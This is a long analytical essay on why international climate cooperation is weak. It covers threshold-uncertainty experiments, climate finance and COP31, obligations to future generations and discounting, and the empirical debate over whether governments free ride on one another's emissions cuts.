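When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups succeeded, compared with none of 20 when it was unknown, a difference large enough that sample size is not a problem. Only four of the groups with an unknown threshold bought enough chips to have any chance of success, and the best of these still faced an 80 percent risk of failure.

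The payoffs explain the collapse. When the threshold is 150 and the other nine players buy 15 chips each, a player who buys none saves €6 but loses €15.75. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the risk of catastrophe by only one percentage point. The chip costs €1 and is worth 20 cents to its buyer, 15 cents from the lower risk and the usual 5 cents, but it is worth €2 to the whole group. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, although the players have nearly as much to gain from cooperating. Compared with buying nothing, full cooperation would have earned each player €16.50 with the known threshold and €14 with the unknown one.

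Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation. Scientists' uncertainty about the threshold for catastrophe may therefore hinder cooperation more than their disagreement about how bad the catastrophe would be.

The players were more generous than the theory predicted. When the threshold was unknown, selfish players would have bought no chips, but these groups bought nearly 80 on average. Players most often bought just the ten cheap chips, which together cost €1. Many contributed while it was cheap and stopped when it became expensive, much as governments have done.

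Both failures with a known threshold happened because one player bought far fewer chips than pledged. Only two of the 200 players did this, but at that rate, if nobody compensates, a group of ten would fail about one time in ten and a group of 200 nearly nine times in ten. A climate treaty that aimed for a known threshold would therefore need some margin for error.

With these payoffs, the last expensive chip is worth its cost to the buyer only if the range of possible thresholds is less than about 16 chips wide, or roughly 5 percent either side of 150. Barrett and Dannenberg tested for such a dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behavior changed sharply around it. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), a warning that narrowed the threshold to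 within 10 percent of its value helped groups cooperate, though not reliably, while one that narrowed it to within 30 percent did not help.

Climate scientists cannot locate thresholds nearly that precisely. A 2022 assessment in *Science* by David Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the threshold for losing the Greenland ice sheet at about 1.5°C of warming, with a possible range of 0.8°C to 3°C. Every 200 gigatons of carbon dioxide adds roughly 0.1°C, so that range covers about 4,400 gigatons, more than a century of emissions at the current rate. The official limits of 1.5°C and 2°C are precise, but governments chose them, and passing either need not cause an abrupt change.

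Suppose that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the Greenland range, and that crossing it would cost the United States $44 trillion, well over a year of its output. Each ton of emissions avoided anywhere would then be worth an extra $10 to the United States. The true figure would be lower, because the ice would take centuries to melt. Like ordinary damage, then, an uncertain threshold adds a few dollars to the national social cost of carbon and leaves the incentive to free ride in place.

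According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, earlier experiments found that players still contribute more when there is a threshold they can't locate than when damage is only gradual. Talk of dangerous climate change may therefore have led governments to do somewhat more, but not enough.

### Testing the Paris Agreement on students

Shortly before the 2015 Paris conference, Barrett and Dannenberg tested the conference's pledge-and-review method in a similar game with an unknown threshold. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that players with a review agreed on a higher collective goal and pledged more than players without one, but contributed barely more.

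This fits the weak record of the Paris Agreement, except that the players fell short of their pledges, whereas governments have mostly pledged too little. In the 2012 experiment, groups that didn't know the threshold pledged nearly as much as they had proposed, then contributed half of what they had pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg warned that countries might likewise emit more than they had pledged for 2020, but China, the EU and the United States all met their main pledges for that year, the United States with help from the pandemic.

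The likely reason is that the students faced no consequences for breaking a promise, since they played anonymously and the game ended once they had paid. A government that misses a target at least faces criticism, so it promises what it expects to do anyway. If that is right, reviews may restrain cheating among governments better than they did among students, but they may also encourage modest pledges.

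### How far students can stand in for governments

The experiments leave out much of what governments can do. In Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 game, players could not retaliate in a later round, tax one another's exports, or offer to pay for another player's chips. A group's failure in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence that a treaty using those tools would fail. The players also decided only on their own behalf and bore all the consequences within the hour.

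Some experiments have relaxed these limits. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), players elected representatives to decide for their groups and could vote them out after each game. Voters favored representatives who held back and made the others pay. In one respect, then, cooperation may be harder among governments than among students, since elections may select tougher negotiators than chance would. But the other groups' representatives largely covered the shortfall, so tough negotiators had more effect on who paid than on whether the target was met.

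Longer games have given more encouraging results. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* describes two Spanish experiments in which groups of six played one round a day for 28 days. In the earlier one, Aron Szekely and colleagues found that a higher risk of disaster strengthened social norms of cooperation. Communication also seems to help. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could share their feelings and expectations, even when the groups were culturally mixed. Communication did not sway committed free riders, but it made the other players less likely to give up when their group fell behind. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* favors combining local and global cooperation over relying on global cooperation alone.

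The games are still limited because nearly all players have the same task. Martin and colleagues point out that everyone in the games contributes tokens or money, whereas under real climate policy a farmer plants trees and a city dweller gives up a car. Governments can also disagree about whether protecting a forest is worth as much as closing a coal mine. The games leave out the financial interests of mine owners and the pressure on politicians to win miners' votes.

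For these reasons, a success rate of 50 percent among students is almost no guide to whether 200 governments will succeed. Comparisons within an experiment are more useful. Barrett and Dannenberg drew all their players from the same student population, so the gap between 18 successes and none must come from what players knew about the threshold, not from one set being greedier or more shortsighted. Of all the features tested, uncertainty about the threshold has by far the strongest evidence of an effect, and Martin and colleagues list it among the things that harm cooperation across the climate studies they reviewed. A low risk of loss also makes groups contribute less, although that was the sensible choice when the risk was 10 percent. There is weaker evidence that inequality and a lack of communication make cooperation harder.

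Governments face an unknown threshold, great inequality and, in many cases, a risk that seems distant. Even people who readily cooperate in an easier game might do badly under those conditions, so weak climate policy does not by itself mean that governments are unusually selfish.

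## Unequal countries and future generations

Unlike Hardin's herders, who are all alike, governments differ in how much they have emitted, how rich they are and how badly warming will hurt them. A herder who overgrazes the pasture this year has less grass for his own cattle next year, whereas much of the harm from this year's emissions will fall on people who are not yet born.

### Who emits, who is rich and who gets hurt

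Dividing EDGAR's emissions for 2025 by population gives a world average of about 6.6 tons per person. Incomes in the table are rounded.

| | Share of world emissions | Tons per person | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.1% | 17 | $90,000 |
| China | 29.5% | 11 | $14,000 |
| European Union | 5.8% | 7 | $47,000 |
| India | 8.3% | 3 | $2,800 |
| Afghanistan | 0.06% | 0.7 | $400 |

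The average person in China now emits more than the average European but has less than a third of the income. Over the industrial era, the United States has emitted the most carbon dioxide, followed by China and then the EU, according to Mongabay India's *India recorded world’s largest absolute rise in emissions, finds UNEP* (2025).

In *A Comparative Analysis of Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Developed and Developing Countries*, Beynon, Wickstead and Veale (2026) checked the common belief that rich countries caused nearly all the warming so far against the main databases. The 1992 climate convention lists 42 countries as developed, with 17 percent of the world's people. It obliges 23 of them to provide climate finance, which is money to help developing countries cut emissions and cope with warming.

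| Share of world total | All 42 developed countries | The 23 that must provide finance |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases since 1850 | 49–51% | 36–39% |
| Carbon dioxide since 1850, without land use | 62% | 49% |
| Greenhouse gases since 1990 | 36–39% | 29–32% |

Most of the colleagues and contacts Beynon informally polled put the 23 countries' share above 75 percent. Attributing colonies' emissions to the empires that ruled them adds only about 5 percentage points to the first row. But low-income countries have produced just 2 to 3 percent of the total since 1850.

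*Which Countries Have Exceeded Their Carbon Budgets?* (Ritchie, 2026) counts only emissions beyond each country's carbon budget and finds that the 23 countries account for a higher share, 60 to 66 percent. But their share has fallen steadily over the past decade, and China and the Gulf states are now among the largest overshooters.

The poorest countries also suffer most. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, reported in 2022 that death rates from floods, droughts and storms had been 15 times as high in highly vulnerable regions as in the least vulnerable ones. In *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner says this is because poor countries depend more on farming and other activities that the weather can ruin, and have less money to protect themselves. He adds that poor countries are badly placed to hold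 rich ones to account.

### When a deal needs a payment

In the original two-country game, a cut costs $6 billion and brings each country $4 billion. If each cut instead brought A $5.5 billion and B only $2.5 billion, perhaps because B is cold or sells oil, the benefits would still add up to $8 billion.

| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| A cuts | 5, −1 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| A does not cut | 5.5, −3.5 | 0, 0 |

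If both cut, A gains 5 and B loses 1. B therefore prefers no deal, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Gardiner notes that doubts about national costs and benefits can have the same effect, because some governments wonder whether they might be better off with a warmer climate.

A can solve this by paying B. A payment of $3 billion leaves each country with a gain of $2 billion, as in the original game. Any payment between $1 billion and $5 billion leaves both better off than no deal, but each extra dollar B receives comes out of A's gain.

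Bargaining over that range can fail even when both countries are sensible. Suppose A doesn't know whether B would lose $1 billion or $4 billion by joining, and thinks both are equally likely. If A offers a little over $4 billion, B always accepts and A gains almost $1 billion. If A offers a little over $1 billion, B accepts half the time, and A gains almost $2 billion on average. A therefore makes the low offer, and half the time there is no deal, even though a deal would have benefited both. B can't fix this by saying its losses are high, because it would say so either way.

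If A were a group of ten rich countries, each would also want the other nine to pay. Bourany finds that, because of free riding, even a worldwide climate club could transfer at most about as much to its poorer members as governments promised at COP29 in 2024.

Self-interested payments would go to countries that lose by cutting emissions, which are often not the countries that warming hurts most. If each ton avoided is worth $29 to the United States, ending all of Afghanistan's emissions would be worth less than $1 billion a year to it, so self-interest would justify paying Afghanistan very little. Saudi Arabia could cut far more, but few parliaments would vote to pay it to do so.

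### Climate finance up to COP31

In 2009 rich countries promised developing countries $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, and they met that goal two years late. At COP29, governments agreed on at least $300 billion a year by 2035, though developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion.

Pledges have since fallen. Most of the old ones expired in 2025, and Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, calculates that rich countries have pledged $11.7 billion a year in public money for the next few years, down from about $40 billion. Only five countries have made new multi-year pledges, and the UK is the only major donor among them. The total may recover, since Germany, France and Japan could still announce theirs. The experts Gabbatiss consulted blamed wars, tight budgets and the rise of the far right, which are mostly pressures inside donor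 countries rather than bargaining tactics.

Governments also disagree about who owes what. The 23 countries would owe $147 billion of the $300 billion if they paid according to their share of global carbon dioxide emissions since 1850, excluding land use. They might owe as little as $87 billion if their share were based on all greenhouse gases since 1990. Both measures are defensible. Counting from 1850 includes all the industrial emissions that are warming the planet. The case for 1990, when the IPCC published its first report, is that countries should be held responsible only for what they emitted once they knew the danger. Each government can therefore choose a defensible measure that lowers its own bill. China and the Gulf states have no formal duty to pay because they are not on the convention's list.

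At COP31, the main dispute over money was about adaptation, which means coping with warming through measures like sea walls and hardier crops. Governments had already called for tripling adaptation funding.

- African countries asked for a place for the issue on the conference agenda and failed to get one, according to Mutsila (2026), in *SA’s triple adaptation fails to make COP31 agenda*.
- Hong (2026), in *Parties clash over adaptation finance re*, reports that developing countries wanted a baseline and a path toward the target, while developed countries proposed having no text on the subject.
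- Negotiators then dropped a figure of $120 billion from the draft, according to Eco-Business' *COP31 draft retains adaptation finance pledge*.

Even tripled funding would meet less than a third of vulnerable countries' needs, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the conference, according to UN News.

These disputes fit the bargaining example only in part. A sea wall in Bangladesh doesn't reduce warming, so German taxpayers who help fund it get no climate benefit unless Bangladesh cuts emissions in return. Donors can therefore be reluctant to pay for adaptation even when no bargain has failed.

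The Antalya pact ultimately failed over fossil fuels rather than money. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) describes widening rifts over finance and historical responsibility, but Chatterjee and Kung report that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weak terms on finance. Eco-Business' *COP31 falls short, and not just on fossil fuels* reports that around 90 countries rejected it, including the bloc of least developed countries, whereas Chatterjee and Kung describe that bloc as split. Although COP31 is good evidence that governments can't agree on payments, it gives little support to the claim that this disagreement is what prevents a deal.

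### Explaining without blaming

Some critics object that saying "we all overuse the commons" blames poor farmers as much as oil companies. Scientific American partly answers this by treating nations and fossil fuel companies as the main actors. A more general reply is that explaining people's actions by their incentives neither assigns blame nor excuses anyone. The model also does not require users to be equal, as Nordhaus's calculation for states of different sizes shows.

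This reply is correct, but the model still leaves out responsibility for past emissions. It starts from the situation without a deal, so money from A to B looks like a purchase, and A would have to pay B even if B had caused most of the warming. People who think that polluters should pay see the same money as a debt, or think it should flow in the other direction. Past emissions don't enter the calculation because nobody can undo them, but anger about them can still affect the result. In bargaining experiments, people often reject offers that would leave them better off because they find them insulting. If governments do this too, unequal responsibility is one of the causes of weak cooperation, and a model that ignores it is incomplete even as an explanation.

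### Costs for people who can't object

Gardiner criticizes the commons account for a different reason, that it treats each country as representing all its citizens, present and future. Governments may mostly serve people who are alive now, who get the cheap energy while later generations get much of the damage. Gardiner cites an estimate by the climate scientist David Archer that 17 to 33 percent of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the air after 1,000 years.

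He imagines generations that never overlap, each of which can spend $6 trillion to spare the next one $10 trillion of damage. If every generation pays, each gains $4 trillion except the first, which loses $6 trillion because nobody came before it to help. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the players prefer cooperation by everyone to cooperation by nobody, but here the first generation does not. The second generation has no more incentive to pay than the first, because by the time it chooses, the first has already paid or not, and paying makes the second $6 trillion worse off in both cases.

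The usual remedies also fail between generations, because people in 2150 can't bargain with anyone alive today, return their favors or retaliate against them. Ostrom's villagers, by contrast, could fine rule-breakers, and states can threaten one another with tariffs. Gardiner (2013), in *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, therefore calls it a mistake to speak of an "intergenerational prisoner's dilemma". He also criticizes DeCanio and Fremstad's survey of climate games for assuming that both countries would rather cut emissions together than both pollute. This assumption rules out the possibility that people alive today prefer to pollute and leave others to bear the harm.

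Nordhaus also wrote, in his paper on climate clubs, that "temporal free-riding" adds to free riding among countries when the present generation enjoys the benefits of high emissions and future generations bear the harm. The term is a little misleading, because a free rider benefits from cuts that others make, and cuts made in 2100 do nothing for people who died in 2080. The present generation is instead passing harm on to later ones. Nordhaus's remedy addresses only free riding among countries, since his tariffs would enforce whatever carbon price the club's present members choose.

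### What a distant loss is worth today

That price depends heavily on the discount rate, the percentage by which a future cost or benefit loses value for each year of delay. Suppose that a ton of carbon dioxide emitted today will do $1,000 of damage in 100 years. If incomes grow by 1.5 percent a year, people will be about 4.4 times as rich by then, and economists often assume that losing a dollar will matter 4.4 times less to them. The damage then counts as about $226 today. The same adjustment would apply when comparing a rich person with a poor person alive at the same time, so it doesn't favor the living over future generations.

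Now suppose that the government discounts the damage by another 1.5 percent a year simply because it is in the future. Economists call this pure time preference. The discount rate rises to 3 percent, and the damage counts as only $52. A cut that costs $100 a ton is then no longer worth making.

Nordhaus has defended rates like this by pointing to what investments earn. At 3 percent a year, $52 grows to $1,000 in a century, so future people could gain as much from an investment as from a cut in emissions. This is a good argument only if somebody leaves the money invested for them, because if the present generation spends it, future people get the damage without compensation.

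Small changes in the discount rate greatly change the estimated damage. The EPA's figure of $190 a ton assumes a rate of about 2 percent. At 1.5 percent it would be $340, and at 2.5 percent $120. A self-interested state not only discounts future damage but also counts only the share that falls within its own borders.

### A world government of the living

A world government would solve the problem if rivalry among states were its only cause. In the ten-state example, each ton of emissions does $200 of damage. Suppose $60 of this falls on people alive today and $140 on people not yet born.

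| Cut by each state (gigatons) | If governments count everyone's losses | If governments count only living people's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rival states | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| One world government | 2.0 | 0.6 |

A world government that served only the living would make 30 percent of the best cut in emissions. It would have no other governments to free ride on, so the tragedy of the commons can't explain the remaining 70 percent. Gardiner draws the same distinction when he warns that a generation may solve the commons problem among its own members and still leave later generations badly off.

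Gardiner also believes that the problem between generations matters more for the climate than the one between countries. In this example it matters less, because rivalry between countries divides the cut by ten, while neglect of future generations divides it by a little over three. In Nordhaus's calculation, states acting separately set an average carbon price that is 12 percent of the efficient one. For neglect of future generations to do as much harm, living people would have to ignore 88 percent of the damage. Gardiner doesn't estimate how much they ignore, so his ranking is unproven. But he may be right that the problem between generations is harder to solve, because future people cannot take part in negotiations.

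The treaty record doesn't settle whether Gardiner's theory or the theory of rival states is right, because modest action fits both. In *Paris in a Stormy Climate*, Gardiner argues that a quarter of a century of weak agreements has confirmed his analysis. He expects governments to do enough to protect older people and elites and to appear to be making progress. Daniel Shahar and David Schmidtz, whom he answers in the same article, think the failure of Paris is normal in diplomacy. A large sacrifice by present voters that mainly helped people after 2100 would be better evidence against Gardiner.

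### Grandchildren, and damage already here

Real generations overlap, and most people care about their children and grandchildren. A child born this year could easily live to see 2100. Gardiner accepts that overlap complicates his argument but doubts that it solves the problem.

People care less about descendants who are further in the future. If their concern halves with every generation of 30 years, that is equivalent to a pure time preference of about 2.3 percent a year, and harm a century away gets only a tenth of its full weight. Families that care about their descendants also face a commons problem. A grandmother who spends $1,000 on cutting her emissions helps everyone's grandchildren a tiny amount, but she could leave the whole $1,000 to her own. She might still vote for a carbon tax that makes all grandparents contribute. Concern for descendants therefore does the most good where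 a government can act on it for everyone. The Netherlands, for example, spends more than €1 billion a year on flood defenses planned decades ahead, although these also protect today's voters and protect only the Netherlands.

The other reply is that the damage has already begun. In 2014 Katharine Ricke and Ken Caldeira calculated that the warming from a ton of carbon dioxide peaks only about ten years after its release. Burke's estimate of the harm that American emissions had already done by 2020 also suggests that some of the consequences reach polluters soon. Gardiner's argument from delay is therefore weaker than it looked in 2006, although it still holds for rising seas and melting ice sheets, which take centuries to respond.

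People who suffer from warming may not respond by cutting emissions. A city that has just had a deadly heat wave can save lives next summer with air conditioning, but closing its coal plant would make almost no difference to next summer's heat. Gardiner fears that severe warming could even push a generation to emit more in self-defense, as the city would if it ran its new air conditioners on coal power.

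## Whether governments wait for one another

Models and games played by students show why a government might hold back. Since 2020, political scientists have argued about whether more than three decades of governments' taxes, laws and pledges show any sign of free riding.

### Carbon taxes before Kyoto

Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger started the dispute with *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), which separates a strong version of collective action theory from weaker ones. In the strong version, no government adopts a costly climate policy until a treaty restrains free riders. In a weaker version, some governments act without one, but what they do depends on what others do. Aklin and Mildenberger argue that the strong version fails in many important cases, and that conflict within countries could equally explain the patterns people cite for any version.

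Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, Sweden and Norway in 1991, and Denmark in 1992, all before the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Sweden's tax began at 250 kronor per ton of carbon dioxide, about $40 at the time, and has since risen to well over $100.

Aklin and Mildenberger's other main example is the EU's emissions market. President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001, which gave European governments an excuse to abandon it too. They ratified it the next year, passed the law creating the market in 2003, and opened the market in January 2005, a month before the protocol took effect. Aklin and Mildenberger also counted climate policies from 1990 to 2010 and found that governments kept adopting them whether or not a treaty dealt with free riding.

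None of these governments waited for everyone else to act, but they did worry about foreign competitors. In 1993 Sweden cut the carbon tax on manufacturers to a quarter of what households paid. The EU gave its factories so many free permits that the permit price fell almost to zero in 2007. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated that the EU's carbon market lowered emissions by only about 0.5 percent a year between 2008 and 2016.

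### What a free rider would do

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of collective action predict neither reciprocity nor inaction without a treaty, so finding neither is not evidence against those models. The ten-state example illustrates this, since each state makes a tenth of the best cut whatever the others do. An observer would see ten governments with climate policies, none reacting to the others, and might wrongly conclude that free riding was not a problem.

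In *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) stood by their conclusion that such evidence is lacking. Their challenge is fair, because if free riders may respond to other countries' cuts by cutting less, cutting more or changing nothing, defenders of the free-riding account have to name some other observation that would count against it.

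The size of each country's effort is an obvious place to look for free-riding. A self-interested country that bears half a percent of the world's climate damage would set a carbon price of only about $1.20 a ton. Sweden's share is roughly that size, and its first carbon tax was more than 30 times as high. Part of the difference arises because Sweden halved its older energy tax when it introduced the carbon tax, and used the revenue to help pay for a cut in income tax. But a Swedish government that cared only about Sweden's climate would have had little reason to make these changes.

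Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022) tested this reasoning in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*. If free riding were the main reason for lax policy, larger countries should have higher carbon prices, because they suffer a larger share of the damage from their own emissions. They found no such effect in 2020 carbon prices after allowing for other differences between countries. The test includes only a few very large countries, and it leaves out subsidies and regulations, which the United States uses much more than carbon prices. Even so, the free-riding model does badly at explaining which countries act.

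The tragedy of the commons also predicts more total action than governments have taken. By the World Bank's 2025 count, carbon prices covered about 28 percent of world emissions at an average of about $19 a ton, or roughly $5 a ton averaged over all emissions. Nordhaus's index implies about $29 a ton if each state pursues its own interest. Fuel taxes, subsidies and efficiency standards make the true effort larger than $5. But if the big emitters do less than their own interest alone would justify, something besides free riding must be holding them back.

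The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. The table sorts the evidence by claim: underprovision, strategic substitutes (cutting less because others cut more) or conditional cooperation (cutting only if others do).

| | Underprovision | Strategic substitutes | Conditional cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic carbon taxes | Against, for small countries | No bearing | Against, except in how governments treated industry |
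| EU emissions market | Little bearing, since the early price was so low | Slightly in favor, since Europe acted as America withdrew | Against |
| Policy counts, 1990–2010 | No bearing, since a count doesn't measure tons | Slightly against | Unclear, since governments may have acted together or separately |

Kennard and Schnakenberg are therefore right that the record Aklin and Mildenberger assembled can't refute the free-riding model. But it does show that governments can act without a binding treaty, contrary to what many diplomats believed between Kyoto and Copenhagen.

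### Laws in 200 countries

Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, tests whether emissions cuts are strategic substitutes, meaning that a government cuts less when others cut more. Many formal models assume this, including Kennard and Schnakenberg's. In a footnote, Melnick distinguishes strategic substitution from underprovision, which is harder to test because researchers would first have to know how much abatement would be best.

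The main data cover climate laws that 199 countries and the EU adopted from 1990 to 2024. Melnick compared each country's laws in a given year with the number all the others had passed the year before, allowing for permanent differences between countries and for each country's trend. On average, a country passed at least one climate law in about a third of the years. If the other countries' total doubled, a country's chance of passing a law the next year was about 19 percentage points higher.

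Melnick also used two indexes of how strict environmental and climate policies are, one covering 40 mostly large economies and the other 50. When average strictness in other countries was a point higher, a country's own score the following year was 0.86 points higher on one index and 0.84 on the other. If governments loosened their policies when others tightened theirs, these numbers should have been negative.

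Such results could also appear if something else made many governments act at about the same time. The data would make this look like governments responding to one another, because in any one year "the laws of all other countries" is nearly the same number for Brazil as for Belgium, since each leaves out only itself. The 7,000 observations therefore contain only about 35 substantially different values of that number, one for each year. On the strictness indexes, if every country drifted upward together for any reason, the typical country would move by about one point for each point that the average moved. Before Melnick allowed for national trends, the estimates were 0.99 and 1.01.

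Melnick acknowledges this problem and describes the results as probes of a modeling assumption "rather than as causal statements". In a later version, Melnick adds checks, such as weighting countries by their emissions or income per person, and gets similar results. But weighting countries differently can't remove an influence that reached all of them.

Many of the laws also do nothing to cut emissions. The database includes laws on adaptation, climate research and compensation for damage, as well as some government plans that aren't laws. If a country passed a law to build sea walls because its neighbors refused to cut emissions, that law would count as evidence that climate action spreads.

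### Two American elections

To get closer to cause and effect, Melnick studied other governments' behavior around two American presidential elections. Donald Trump promised in 2016 to leave the Paris Agreement, and Joe Biden promised in 2020 to return. If cuts are strategic substitutes, other countries should have passed more laws after Trump's victory and fewer after Biden's. Melnick tested whether the monthly rate of new laws changed abruptly at each election date. The ranges below are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals.

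| | Trump's victory, 2016 | Biden's victory, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly chance that a country adopted a climate law | 10.9% | 11.6% |
| Change at the election, in percentage points | −2.0 | +7.0 |
| Range | −5.7 to +1.7 | +3.1 to +10.9 |

The 2016 result is indistinguishable from no change, although Melnick writes that other countries "followed suit and enacted fewer climate laws". The 2020 result is large, perhaps too large for the election to explain. Parliaments usually take months or years to pass a climate law, so most of the laws they adopted that winter must have been under way before anyone knew who had won. The Paris Agreement had also invited governments to submit new pledges and long-term strategies by the end of 2020, and many were writing pandemic recovery plans. Melnick checked that the result survived adjustments for the calendar month and for national trends, but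 neither adjustment would remove the effect of a deadline that fell in the weeks after the election.

Some of the biggest climate pledges came before Biden won. China promised in September 2020 to become carbon neutral by 2060, and Japan and South Korea set net-zero targets for 2050 in the last week of October. China made its promise while the United States was withdrawing from the Paris Agreement, which is hard to reconcile with waiting for Washington, although all three governments may have expected Biden to win.

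The elections are also a poor test of strategic substitutes because the effect should be tiny. In the earlier example with convex damage, the nine other states undid about 8 percent of one state's extra cut. At the same rate, if a new president raised American emissions by half a gigaton a year, the rest of the world would cut about 40 million tons more, a little less than Norway emits. Nobody could detect a change that small by counting laws. Melnick's results do rule out a strong tendency for other countries to do less when America acts, but a sensible version of the free-riding model never predicted one.

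### Learning that climate policy pays

Melnick attributes the positive correlations to learning. Nobody knows how much a country will gain from moving to clean energy, but each government has private information, such as its own engineers' forecasts. When one country chooses its policy first and spends heavily, the other infers that the first country's information was encouraging.

The leader's effort then has two opposing effects on the follower. It leaves less for the follower to gain from further cuts, which is the usual temptation to free ride, but it also makes the follower more hopeful about what its own effort will bring. In a simplified version of the model, the follower gains R × √A, where A is the two countries' total effort and R reflects how much benefit the follower expects from green policy. It loses 1 for each unit of its own effort. The follower adds effort until one more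 unit brings a gain of exactly 1, which happens when A = (R/2)².

With R at 6, it wants a total of 9.

| What the follower sees and believes | Total it wants | Its own effort |
|---|---|---|
| Leader does 1, R = 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Leader does 2, R still 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Leader does 2, R rises to 7 | 12.25 | 10.25 |

If the follower learns nothing, it cuts its own effort by as much as the leader adds. But if the leader's example raises R by just over 5 percent, learning cancels that reduction, and a larger rise makes the follower do more than before. Real governments face rising costs, so they offset each other's cuts much less than the follower does here, and a smaller rise in R would be enough. Melnick concludes that learning has the larger effect when countries' optimism about green policy outweighs the risk of paying for something that might fail.

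Even when learning wins, the two countries still cut less than would be best for both.

Some governments appear to have learned from others. Before South Korea's 2020 election, President Moon Jae-in's party campaigned on a Green New Deal and named the EU's plan as its template. Korean and European officials later compared their policies in a working group. At Copenhagen in 2009, South Africa unexpectedly promised to cut emissions by 34 percent below projected levels by 2020. Melnick cites observers who think that pledges by China, India and Brazil may have prompted it. But the promise depended on foreign money and technology, so South Africa may have been bargaining as much as learning.

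Melnick's statistical evidence for learning is weaker. In 31 European and Latin American countries, policy tended to be stricter when people considered climate change more serious. But the model is about whether people expect investments such as wind farms to make money, and a voter can doubt that while still thinking warming is a disaster. Melnick also used a survey of about 900 climate negotiators and scientists, who rated other countries' pledges from 1 to 5. When a respondent rated a pledge one point more ambitious, policy in the following years was about 0.02 points stricter on a ten-point scale. This association is statistically significant but very small, and the experts may have been good at guessing which governments were serious.

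### Cheap solar panels and well-connected countries

Falling technology costs could produce Melnick's correlations without any government watching another. When the price of solar power drops by 90 percent, ministers in Chile and Vietnam can both start passing laws to connect solar farms to the grid because each is responding to the lower price. German and Chinese subsidies helped make the panels cheap, but a government that had never heard of those subsidies would respond in the same way.

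The best way to encourage further action depends on which of these happened. If governments copy successful policies, publishing results and sending experts abroad will help. If they respond to prices, funding research and early factories will do more. If they wait for reassurance that others will do their part, they need visible commitments from other governments.

A better test would compare countries that were looking at different examples in the same year. The political scientist Sam Rowan did this for Paris Agreement pledges in a 2025 study, which Melnick cites as evidence of conditional cooperation. Of the 112 countries whose pledges Rowan could quantify in both 2015 and 2021, 73 strengthened their targets, 9 left them unchanged and 30 weakened them.

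Rowan then compared countries' 2021 targets with the earlier targets of their trading partners and of fellow members of international organizations. When the trade-weighted average of its partners' 2015 targets was one percentage point stronger, a country's 2021 target was about one point stronger, allowing for its own 2015 target. The result held for trade in steel, cement and other energy-intensive goods, where a free rider would have had the best chance to win business. Targets were also stronger among countries whose fellow members had set strong ones. When Rowan included both kinds of ties in the same analysis, the link with fellow members' targets remained, but the link with trading partners' targets mostly disappeared.

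This is the best evidence that governments match one another, because a worldwide fall in the price of solar panels can't by itself explain why Rowan's results differ from one network to the next. But countries that share many organizations are also alike in other ways. Denmark and the Netherlands, for example, sit on the same committees and have similar incomes, voters and coastlines. Rowan allowed for fossil fuel revenue, industry and renewable power, but no such list can cover every similarity. Rowan also measured promises, and a government can match a neighbor's promise without matching its effort.

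Carbon pricing also seems to spread. Manuel Linsenmeier and colleagues found in 2023 that when one country adopts a carbon price, others become more likely to follow. They calculated that for most countries, adopting one could lead to larger emissions cuts abroad than at home. These estimates, like Melnick's, have to separate imitation from common causes.

Economists have also found that the rest of the world pledged between 2.5 and 10.8 tons of emissions cuts for each ton the United States pledged. They suggest that American policy can lead other countries to pledge cuts. But the ratio would be the same if those countries had set their pledges without considering the United States.

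### What voters want from other countries

Governments might wait for one another because voters insist on it. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reviews a decade of surveys on whether they do, and the answers depend a good deal on how researchers asked the question.

In 2014 Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz reported on public opinion in 26 countries and found little enthusiasm for cutting emissions if and only if other countries did. People did not want their own country to do less when others did too little, though they wanted it to do more when others did more. They also supported economic sanctions against polluters and were willing to shame them in public, especially for breaking a treaty.

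Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked people in 2013 to compare possible climate agreements. Support was higher when more countries took part and when the members produced a larger share of world emissions. In later work with Van Lieshout in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, they traced the wish for reciprocity mainly to a sense of fairness. The two sets of results are compatible, because someone can prefer a treaty with 160 members to one with 20 and still want a carbon tax if there is no treaty at all.

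Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer tested how people respond when other countries break their promises. In experiments in China and the United States, news of such failures did little to reduce support for the Paris Agreement. In a survey of four countries, Scandinavians cared more about reciprocity than North Americans did. This is odd if reciprocity holds governments back, since Norway and Sweden were among the first to tax carbon.

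Aklin and colleagues then ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in large emitting countries. They first told participants that countries needed to cut emissions by an average of 30 percent by 2030, and asked what their own country should promise. Later they described another country's pledge, set 10 percentage points below, equal to, or 10 points above the participant's answer, and asked again. In some versions, the last 10 points of the foreign pledge depended on other countries doing the same.

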